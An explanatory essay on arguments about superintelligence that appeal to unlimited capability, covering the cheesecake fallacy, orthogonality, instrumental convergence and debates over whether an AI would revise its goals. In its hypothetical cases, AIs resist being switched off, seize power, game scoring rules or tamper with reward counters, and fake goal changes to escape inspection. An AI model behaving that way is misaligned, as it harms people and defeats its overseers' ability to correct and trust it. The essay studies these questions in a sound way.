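# Appeals to unlimited AI capability by optimists and pessimists

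## What are optimists and pessimists accused of?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Pessimists expect such a system to be disastrous by default, while optimists expect it to be beneficial by default. Because neither side can examine one yet, their arguments tend to include a step that nobody can explain in detail, and it is always possible to fill the gap by saying that a sufficiently intelligent AI could manage it. This is an appeal to unlimited capability, and it leaves out how the AI would do the thing and what that would require. Critics accuse both camps of making the appeal only where it suits them. They say pessimists assume the AI has unlimited power, a perfect ability to deceive and goals it never questions, while optimists assume it can provide cures and will be wise and restrained, without granting it a comparable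 power to harm.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) put the two kinds of argument next to each other in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Slightly reworded, they run:

- A powerful enough AI could defeat all human resistance and kill everyone. So we should not build AI.
- A powerful enough AI could invent medical treatments that save millions of lives. So we should build AI.

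Both arguments leave out the premise that the AI would decide to do the thing it is able to do. Yudkowsky adds this premise in brackets each time. Without it, neither conclusion follows. An AI might be able to exterminate us but have no reason to, or be able to cure malaria but work on something else.

He called the mistake the giant cheesecake fallacy, after the argument that because greater intelligence lets you make larger cheesecakes, and a superintelligence could make them the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This argument obviously leaves out whether the AI would want to make cheesecakes. The same omission is harder to spot in the arguments about extermination and medicine, probably because films have made machine revolts familiar and because curing people is what we would do ourselves. His third example, which isn't about life and death, is the argument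 that AI will be better than us at every job and will therefore leave us with nothing to do. It leaves out whether the AI would take the jobs.

He called these arguments fallacious only when nothing supports the missing premise, a condition that people who quote the cheesecake example often leave out. A writer who gives a reason to think that the AI would want to kill us, or to cure us, has not committed the fallacy, even if the reason is a bad one. He also applied the point to people who think a friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and throw off any constraint. He replied that it could, but that being able to change your motives does not give you a motive to change them; he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. The chapter ends with the thought that civilisation is unstable and must eventually become either smarter or extinct.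 He conceded that this is a giant cheesecake too, since minds have motives and do not drift blindly into one end state or the other, but he kept the conclusion as a practical hunch.

### What would the AI want?

Supplying the missing premise is harder than it looks. LessWrong's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, a page on the forum's old wiki, describes the natural next mistake as asking what "an AI" will want, as though all AIs shared a character. Possible designs vary far too widely for that to be true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom nevertheless proposed two general claims about motive that do not depend on any particular design. Both can be explained using an imaginary machine whose only aim is to compute decimals of pi.

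Computing decimals is the machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Acquiring processors is an instrumental goal, because processors help it compute decimals. The machine counts as a superintelligence only if it also outperforms humans at nearly everything else. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills.

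It seems odd that something so good at chemistry and diplomacy should care only about pi. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that it is perfectly possible. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve one goal as well as another. He allows some exceptions at the edges: a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible. It gives no odds that anyone will build the pi machine, and it does not imply that engineers could easily give an AI whatever goal they liked. (Critics object that skill at means and ends is a thinner thing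 than the intelligence needed to take over a planet, which is a dispute of its own.)

A machine with the goal of curing cancer instead of computing pi would also do better with more processors and a steady supply of electricity, and worse if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. A pessimist can use this claim to supply the missing premise without supposing that the machine hates humanity. People use electricity and might switch the machine off. If the pi machine expects to compute more decimals in a world without us than by continuing to cooperate, it has a reason to act against us.

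Bostrom also hedges this claim, writing only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means. He notes that expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that has rivals of similar strength or lacks the technology to gather resources easily. So even the argument about motive depends on assumptions about the machine's surroundings.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, and finds this reassuring. He argues that natural selection gave humans a wish to dominate along with their ability to reason, and that a machine need not have that wish. This seems right as a reply to people who expect an AI to be power-hungry by nature. It doesn't answer the concern about the pi machine, which would seek power only as a means to compute more decimals.

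Careful optimists also supply a motive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, a modern version of the argument from saving millions of lives. But in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says explicitly that he is describing an aligned AI, one whose goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend, and adds that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". The cheesecake objection does not refute his argument or Bostrom's.

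### Where the general argument can fail

Take away the subject matter, and appeals to unlimited capability have roughly this form:

1. The AI is far more intelligent than we are.
2. The task requires intelligence.
3. So the AI will accomplish the task.

An argument like this can be good even if nobody knows the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict where they will end up, because the friend knows the way and means to go to the airport. The prediction also depends on the car having fuel and the roads being open, which Yudkowsky does not mention. An appeal to capability likewise depends on ability, motive and circumstances, and it can fail on any of them.

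Ability depends on whether extra intelligence would be enough for the task. Many tasks require intelligence, but beyond some point more of it doesn't help. No mind can win at noughts and crosses against a child who has learned to force a draw. Amodei asks a useful question in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024): "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar demand of the alchemists, who promised to turn lead into gold but never explained how much lead would make how much gold, or by what mechanism.

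One common definition of intelligence hides this problem. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give the general argument when they write that if two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so the conclusion comes close to being true by definition, because an agent that kept losing would not count as the more intelligent one. But calling a machine superintelligent then amounts to predicting that it will usually win, and good results in mathematics or programming do not by themselves justify the label. On Bostrom's narrower definition, a machine can be a superb planner and still lose. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, avoid conflating intelligence with capability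 by giving each a separate premise in what they take to be the core argument for existential risk from AI.

Motive is the cheesecake premise. It deserves a check even when the ability is beyond doubt.

Circumstances are everything an AI needs besides its own skill and will: tools, materials, time, other people's consent, and the absence of an opponent who can stop it. Amodei's example is an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, make this distinction by splitting "intelligence" into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control however capable the machines become. Pinker goes further, writing that a hostile AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

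The 2008 chapter also contains a good reply to this. Yudkowsky remarks that people who find it sensible that intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if guns had grown on trees. Early humans had no claws or armour to speak of, and they beat the lions with weapons they invented. Intelligence can change the circumstances, and I think both sides should be able to agree that the crux is how fast it can do so, and with what starting materials.

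The pi machine could have some of the three without the others. Suppose someone claims that it would take over a country's electricity supply. It might not be able to work out how. It might work out how, but calculate that the attempt would lose it more decimals than it gained. Or it might have both the plan and the motive, but run in a building whose operators can cut the cable. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone makes a similar division. It treats three questions as open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

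### Too much capability, or capability in the wrong places

Critics of these arguments often fail to distinguish two complaints, and Pinker makes both in his essay. The first is that pessimists exaggerate what intelligence can do. Pinker writes that they treat it as "a miraculous elixir with the power to solve any problem", when a real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and only as fast as events unfold. The second is that they are selective about what AI can do. Their AI is "so brilliant" that it can transmute elements and rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

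The more familiar complaint is exaggeration. Newport makes it against Yudkowsky in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*: "AI is not magic; it's a technology like any other." Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the complaint in *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists "Aren't you imagining impossible sci-fi technology?" among the questions their book takes up. Because the disagreement is about how much an AI could do, critics can also object that a forecast assumes too little. Amodei's forecast for biology draws both objections, though neither critic accuses him of favouring one side. Marginal Revolution finds it too fast, objecting that human imperfections and legal constraints will limit progress more than he allows. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion page on the website GreaterWrong, objects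 that he assumes too many physical limits.

Evidence can settle this kind of disagreement, and some of it already has. Pinker based his case partly on the AI systems available at the time. He described them as limited to problems that don't require step-by-step or abstract reasoning, but the leading models no longer have that limit.

The charge of selectivity doesn't depend on how capable AI turns out to be, because it concerns where people assume capability and where they ignore it. Suppose two people agree that an AI will be about as good as a competent virologist, and no better. The optimist counts on it for vaccines and never mentions that the same knowledge helps someone design a pathogen, while the pessimist dwells on the pathogen and forgets the vaccine. Neither has exaggerated the AI's abilities. Arguments for catastrophe don't have to assume a godlike machine either, and people can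 still apply a more modest premise unevenly. Joseph Carlsmith's argument, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises it, requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, including scientific research.

Conversely, someone who believes that a superintelligence could do absolutely anything, good or bad, may be badly wrong about physics but is not being selective. Two writers usually placed at opposite ends of the debate have at least tried to be even-handed about the level of capability. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people who underestimate intelligence underestimate its good effects as well as its bad ones, and he reflected this in his title, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Amodei's later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats word for word the definition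 of powerful AI from his essay on the benefits, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Sharing a definition helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the arguments that follow treat benefits and risks equally.

Unequal treatment is sometimes correct. Making a poison may be easier than making the antidote, and a given AI may be good at chemistry and bad at judging people. But anyone who relies on such a difference between tasks or abilities has to say what it is. The AI's far greater intelligence than ours can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

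## Can an AI be clever enough to take control yet never revise its goals?

Pessimists often describe a machine that can outwit every government on Earth and yet devotes itself to making paperclips. (The paperclip maximiser is the stock example in this debate, and works in the same way as the pi machine.) To critics this looks like capability in the wrong places, because the machine can rethink everything except what it is for. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turned the complaint into an exact objection. The two philosophers reconstruct the standard argument for catastrophe as follows:

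1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises of the argument are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is that we would lose control of a superintelligence, because it would have all our mental abilities and more of each. Here "intelligence" means general intelligence, the full range of human cognitive abilities. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom's defence of it relies on a narrower notion, instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. Because the meaning changes between the premises,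 the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

A natural reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a machine with general intelligence has both. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and answer that the thesis would then cover only the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and the rest may include an ability to judge which goals are worth having.

If both premises concern general intelligence, the argument uses one meaning throughout, but a pessimist would then have to explain why a mind that exceeds ours in virtually everything could not question and revise its goals as we can. People with general intelligence think about what to aim for as well as how to get it. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether the counting was worth doing, and stop.

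If both premises instead concern instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is safe, but the loss of control needs explaining. Programs already play chess far better than any human, and nobody expects one to escape, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon use the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's example of a computer whose goal is to maximise its chess performance. Like the pi machine, it becomes dangerous once it works out that it needs computing power and electricity.

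To reach that thought, the computer has to widen what they call the frame, meaning whatever a problem-solver treats as relevant. People often do this, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that took over the world would have to think like the general. But if it can look beyond the chessboard and notice the electricity supply, it should also be able to notice that its goal might not be worth pursuing, and they write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary."

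They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On their reading, pessimists allow it thoughts like these:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to pay her.
- It cannot win if somebody turns it off.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

But pessimists rule out thoughts like these:

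- World domination would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate rights.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

The second list mixes different kinds of thought. That people would suffer under world domination is a prediction, and a machine planning to dominate the world would need to make it, if only to prepare for resistance. Most pessimists would also grant the machine a preference for consistent goals, since conflicting goals waste effort. The charge would be fair against anyone who really put these two thoughts out of the machine's reach. The promise and the relative importance of Go are the harder cases, because they require the machine to accept a value judgement.

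Müller and Cannon conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument from superintelligence to extinction, though they allow that they may have overlooked one. They also think that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Four ways to keep a goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within a few months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He holds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four things a pessimist might say about a superintelligence and its goals, and found them all implausible. Häggström goes through them in turn.

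**It cannot reflect on its goals.** He rejects this because people can reflect on their goals, and a machine that couldn't would not be a superintelligence.

Häggström leaves open the possibility that the machine could reflect on its goals but would not. It would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. The general who gives up a battle does this, but she is still trying to win the war, so the example doesn't show anyone revising a final goal. Whether the machine would also reflect on its final goal is less clear. Humans seem to benefit from occasionally standing back from their lives, and they do it more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more. Häggström calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on how the machine is designed.

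The most important case is a machine that reflects on its goals but never revises them. Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, because it has not changed its goal yet. Keeping its present goal almost always leads to more paperclips, so the machine can reason without error and still keep that goal.

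Häggström also rejects the suggestion that an AI would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever the AI acts to achieve.

Pessimists can use the third case to answer the complaint that they draw an arbitrary line. The machine pays attention to electricity because electricity leads to more paperclips. It can think about ecosystems too, but adopting them as its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. This is a reason to expect the machine to be flexible about means but stubborn about ends.

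Häggström also finds an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's word "accessible". A thought may be accessible to a machine in the weak sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the machine can also come to accept it. Every thought on the forbidden list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because it is accessible to us. But greater intelligence can reduce strong accessibility, since a cleverer mind is less likely to accept, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

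Another thought on the forbidden list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. If "utility" is measured by the Go machine's goal, the claim is false, because killing everyone while leaving the number of wins unchanged has a utility of exactly zero. If the claim means that the killing would break the Ten Commandments, or leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well accept it. Häggström imagines it replying, "Yes, but so what". Neither result requires limiting the machine's intelligence.

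Müller and Cannon suspected that this line of defence commits pessimists to relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other, so that extinction is a "risk" only from some people's point of view. Häggström calls that a straw man. He is sceptical of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants. But he says he still argues about the merits of ethical positions almost daily. A pessimist can be a relativist or a realist, so long as the machine's knowledge of ethics doesn't by itself determine what it does.

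### Brilliant, but too dim to follow instructions?

An older version of the complaint concerns instructions instead of ethics. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy, whom Müller and Cannon quote, used the term "singularity paradox" for the fear of superintelligent machines that are "too dumb to possess common sense". Pinker's description of an AI that is brilliant yet imbecilic makes a similar point. In 2014 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, discussed a machine that is told to make people happy and forces them onto a dopamine drip, though it would know that its programmers never meant this. Loosemore argued that a mind able to ignore such clear evidence of its own mistake would not be competent enough to threaten anyone.

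The usual reply is that the machine may understand and not care. Whether this reply works depends on the machine's final goal. If that goal is to do what its programmers mean, then the dopamine drip is a blunder by the machine's own standards, and the critics are right that a superintelligence would be unlikely to make it. But the goal may instead come from, say, a scoring rule that the developers hoped would produce helpful behaviour. The machine can then know exactly what they intended, as an accountant can know what a tax law was for while looking for a way around it, and still have no reason of its own to correct the developers' mistake.

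Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives the same answer about ethics. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is separate from final goals, and moral reasoning is part of intelligence, so a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no wish to act on them. Dung cites game-playing programs that collected points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended. These programs show that a system can be very good at earning a score even when the score is pointless, but they had no grasp of their designers' intentions, so they can't show that a machine would understand those intentions and not care.

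Pessimists who present the dopamine drip story as a misunderstanding therefore deserve the criticism. To avoid it, they have to attribute the failure to how the machine got its goal. That story is less vivid, and it raises the question of how often developers would make such an error.

### The assumption that goals stay put

Häggström identifies a weak point in his own argument. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maximiser could not broaden its outlook and recognise ecosystem preservation as the better goal. He answered that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. This answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending, and he concedes that it has "a bit of circularity to it". If there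 were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would both discover and obey, an AI that became intelligent enough would give up the final goal of making paperclips.

The same move appears in discussions of wireheading, in which an AI learns to tamper with the counter that records its progress instead of making progress. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) says that in this case we were wrong about the AI's final goal, which was a high number on the counter all along. That may be true of a particular machine. But if we reason this way in every case, the claim that an AI won't abandon its final goal becomes impossible to refute, because we would count any goal it abandoned as not having been final.

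Some philosophers dispute the claim that a highly capable AI would keep its goals. Totschnig argues in *Fully autonomous AI* that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal as it develops, and that the opposite view depends on questionable assumptions about what goals are. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment at which it fails.

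A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays as it was. The critic argues that Marian was irrational on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and knowingly chose something that would prevent it. This seems right about Marian as most people would imagine her. One of the paper's authors accepted there that keeping a goal usually helps you achieve it, and said that the argument isn't a prediction of what any agent will do.

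Another participant put the disagreement into symbols, which helps to show what pessimists are assuming. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $V_t$ be the measure of value that the agent holds at that time. One kind of agent chooses whatever maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t),$$

so it scores the whole future by the goal it has now. Another kind maximises the expected value of

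$$\sum_t V_t(s_t),$$

and so scores each moment by whatever goal it will have then. Imagine a machine that makes ten paperclips a day for ten days. At the end of the first day it can swap its goal for one that awards it 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. The first kind of agent compares 100 paperclips with 10, and keeps its goal. The second compares 100 points with 9,010, and swaps. Both are calculating correctly. Häggström's argument applies only to the first kind, and greater intelligence doesn't turn the second kind into the first.

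It also isn't obvious that every agent is one or the other. Humans are the only general intelligences we know well, and we appear to change even our deepest aims. Häggström's explanation is that we are confused about what we want, so we try out different lives until one suits us. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. (Even hunger strikers override the drive to eat without losing it.) He also suggests that many current AI systems get their final goals from a process separate from their reasoning, and that humans may not. Each of these explanations could be right. But Häggström's and the first of Dung's preserve the theory by redescribing the evidence against it, and experiments on existing systems seem a better way to find out how firmly an AI holds its goals.

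Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, who has written in defence of the orthogonality thesis, with a more flexible view, in which an AI's goal may change as the AI reflects until it reaches a stable goal, one that further reflection leaves unchanged. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal can be stable, whereas if there is a morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers and obeys, only one can. There could also be a modest number of stable goals, or none. With a modest number, an AI that revises its goals might end up with better or worse ones depending on where it began, so developers would have to start it close enough to a good stable goal for reflection to lead it there.

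### A machine with a reason to change

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes have a reason to give that goal up. When Bostrom proposed that agents tend to preserve their goals, he listed several exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other agents' trust, or because others have preferences about its goals. It might want to become a different sort of agent, or find that part of a complicated goal takes too many resources to store. Miller and colleagues concentrate on dealings with others, and one of their examples is a game between an AI and a woman called Alice.

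Alice moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AI would like her to play Nice, and promises her a reward if she does. Let's say that the AI cares only about paperclips, that it gets 100 if Alice plays Nice and none if she plays Mean, and that the reward costs it 10. (The numbers are invented.)

1. If Alice plays Nice, the AI can pay her and keep 90 paperclips, or break its promise and keep 100. It will break the promise.
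2. Alice can work this out, so she plays Mean, and the AI gets nothing.
3. Now let the AI rewrite its goal beforehand, so that breaking a promise counts for as much as losing 50 paperclips, and let Alice inspect the change.
4. If Alice plays Nice, breaking the promise is now worth 100 − 50 = 50 to the AI, and keeping it is worth 90. It will pay.
5. Alice can work this out too. She plays Nice, and the AI ends up with 90 paperclips.

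Measured by the AI's original goal, the rewrite is worth 90 paperclips. The reasoning that normally protects a goal recommends changing it here.

An AI will usually revise its goal only if three conditions hold: it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goal. An AI that quickly became more powerful than all others would not care how they treated it, and Miller and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis applies in full to such an AI. They expect some revision among a few rivals of similar strength. Where many AIs compete on the edge of survival and cannot agree to limit the competition, each has to keep giving up more of its original goal to attract partners, until almost nothing is left of it.

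They therefore distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is that nearly any goal can coexist with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak thesis is that for nearly any such pair, there is some environment where the two can coexist. Their examples count only against the strong thesis.

A series of changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would have strongly opposed at the start. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that aims to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating would outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser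 now aims to rid the universe of paperclips, even though it approved each change using the goal it had at the time. It could have protected itself by building in a rule against any later change that its first goal would reject, but its partners would then have had less reason to trust it.

These examples don't support Müller and Cannon's position, because the AI changes its goal in response to a bargain or a threat rather than through ethical insight. In the case Häggström describes, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as large as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts because the deal leaves more paperclips in existence.

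The examples are a problem for a pessimist who assumes that the AI's goal stays fixed throughout. An AI has the most reason to change its goal early on, while it is weak and needs people's trust, and the least reason once nobody can threaten it. A pessimist can reply that pretending to change is even better for the AI if it can avoid being caught, and Miller and colleagues agree that an AI would prefer this. But then the argument depends on how well people can inspect the AI's goals, and so on human abilities as well as the AI's.

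### From possible goals to likely ones

Critics also charge that pessimists show only that a superintelligence could have and keep a goal like making paperclips, then argue as though bad goals were likely. The name of the orthogonality thesis may encourage this inference. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, so a reader can easily take Bostrom to be claiming that you can't infer anything about an AI's goals from its intelligence. If friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, it then seems to follow that an AI will almost certainly have an unfriendly one.

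Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. It would follow that a capable AI is likely to have a goal unlike ours only if something picked the goal at random. A chemist can make an enormous range of compounds, but the ones on sale are those somebody wanted and found a way to produce. In the same way, developers choose what to train an AI on, test the result and discard what they don't like. Bostrom says that we might predict an AI's goals from what its designers set out to build, provided they are competent, or, if they modelled it on a human brain, from that brain. He also says that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human values. That claim about likelihood was reasonable in 2012, but it needs evidence about how people build AI, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't provide.

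Optimists can make the reverse mistake. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The two may tend to develop together, as they did in animals, but a tendency allows exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. A pattern in evolved creatures would not refute that claim, though his argument gives no indication of how common such agents would be.

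Dung's evidence from training shows that, in that setting, skill and goals can vary independently in practice, not just in principle. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising nearly any score they specify. He adds that nobody knows whether this holds for the broad abilities of a superintelligence. Perhaps only some scoring rules can produce those abilities, and those rules also constrain the system's goals.

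Instrumental convergence gives some reason to think that harm is likely and not just possible, but not enough to establish it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have several final goals. Staying switched on may help with one of them but still be the wrong choice overall, if another is human welfare and staying on would be disastrous for us. The pessimist has to add that the AI gives no weight to human welfare, or so little that other goals outweigh it. The tendency to pursue common means may also be weaker than it sounds. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, such agents are biased towards keeping their desires and towards choices that leave them more choices later, but they won't necessarily choose that way.

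Häggström concludes from his conceptual argument that the risk from AI is greater than zero, because nobody can be certain that a superintelligence would discover and obey a true morality. Almost anyone could agree to that. He worries that "nonzero" suggests "very small", and says his own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is around 10%. That estimate rests on a book-length case he makes elsewhere, and the argument about reflection on goals would not be enough to support it.

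Some pessimists do argue for the missing step. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in a reply to critics of their work on AI survival stories, distinguish three challenges: the formation of AI goals that conflict with ours, instrumental convergence, and the uninspiring record of alignment techniques. The claims behind these challenges can each be true or false independently of the others, and evidence about training can support or undermine the first and third.

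### A consistent version

A pessimist who accepts the criticisms above can still put forward an argument with one notion of intelligence throughout:

1. An AI could become much better than people at the reasoning needed to gain control, and could understand human intentions and moral arguments at least as well as we do.
2. It would assess possible changes to its final goals by the goals it already had, and its dealings with others would not give it sufficient reason to trade those goals away.
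3. Its goals would give human survival no weight, or too little to stop it from acting against us.
4. It would have the opportunity to act, and would succeed.

This version doesn't equivocate, because the machine has every ability that Müller and Cannon say a superintelligence should have. It can reflect on its goals, and it judges them by those same goals. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that premises 1 and 3 are compatible. Premise 2 concerns how the AI evaluates its own future and what bargains it can make, and premise 3 concerns what its developers managed to put into it. A mathematician could prove theorems with such a machine for years and learn very little about either premise 2 or premise 3.

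The second premise can be weaker than pessimists usually make it. The AI's goals need to last only long enough for it to do the damage. If it killed everyone to make paperclips and came to regret this a century later, the change would come too late to help us. Optimists who count on the AI to revise its goals therefore have to say when it would do so and why the new goals would be better for us.

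## Would greater intelligence bring moral insight and restraint?

Optimists who expect an AI to revise its goals for the better often assume that morality is there to be discovered, much as the structure of DNA was. A superintelligence would discover it and give up making paperclips, as a chemist gives up a refuted theory. In its strongest form the argument has three premises:

1. Moral realism is true, so some moral claims hold whatever anyone wants.
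2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which claims those are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that finds them out will act on them.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence will behave morally whatever goal its developers gave it. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. The argument needs all three premises, and philosophers dispute each of them. He calls the premise about finding out moral cognitivism, though other philosophers mostly use that term for the view that moral judgements can be true or false. The premise about acting is a strong kind of moral internalism, the view that whoever truly judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it. It has to be strong because other motives can outweigh that one. For example, someone may judge it right to visit a dull relative and still not go.

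Even then, nothing follows about our safety without a fourth premise, which optimists usually leave out: the true morality favours human survival.

Häggström doubts that the Tall Order holds, and remarks on how benign the universe would be if it did. Its laws would allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of it worked for the good.

Pessimists can accept much of the premise that greater intelligence would help a machine discover moral truths. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. A moral realist can support this by comparing ethics with mathematics, where people learned by reasoning, not observation, that there are infinitely many primes. A machine that could outwit us would need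 to be very good at finding truths by reasoning, and it would be strange if it could find all of them except the moral ones.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness because a false morality may not lead to a contradiction. A false mathematical claim usually does eventually, which is how a careful reasoner catches it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and whose beliefs and plans are perfectly consistent. If ethical reasoning mainly consists of removing inconsistencies, more of it would not change this Caligula's goal, but could make him more efficient at pursuing it.

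### From knowing to caring

Followers of David Hume have long disagreed with followers of Immanuel Kant about whether Caligula is making a mistake. Hume thought people use reason to work out how to get what they want, not to decide what to want, so a being could be perfectly rational and have any values at all. According to Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, then AIs that design increasingly intelligent successors will also make them more moral.

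The Kantian argument that greater intelligence brings moral insight could fail in two ways. The kind of intelligence that wins wars and proves theorems may not bring rationality in Kant's sense. Or Kant's concept of rationality may already include moral sense, in which case there is no reason to expect it to come with skill at planning. The Kantian view also creates a problem for developers, because an AI that rejects values it finds irrational may reject the ones they gave it. An optimist therefore can't rely on Kant and also promise that the AI will stay as its makers intended.

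A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog argues for Hume's view by pointing to the variety of possible machines. A superintelligence might develop from a program for fighting wars, winning at chess or comforting lonely people, and it would be surprising if all of these ended up with the same goals. The post adds that Kantian convergence, if it exists, would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might be extremely good at changing the world to suit its ends without being that sort of agent.

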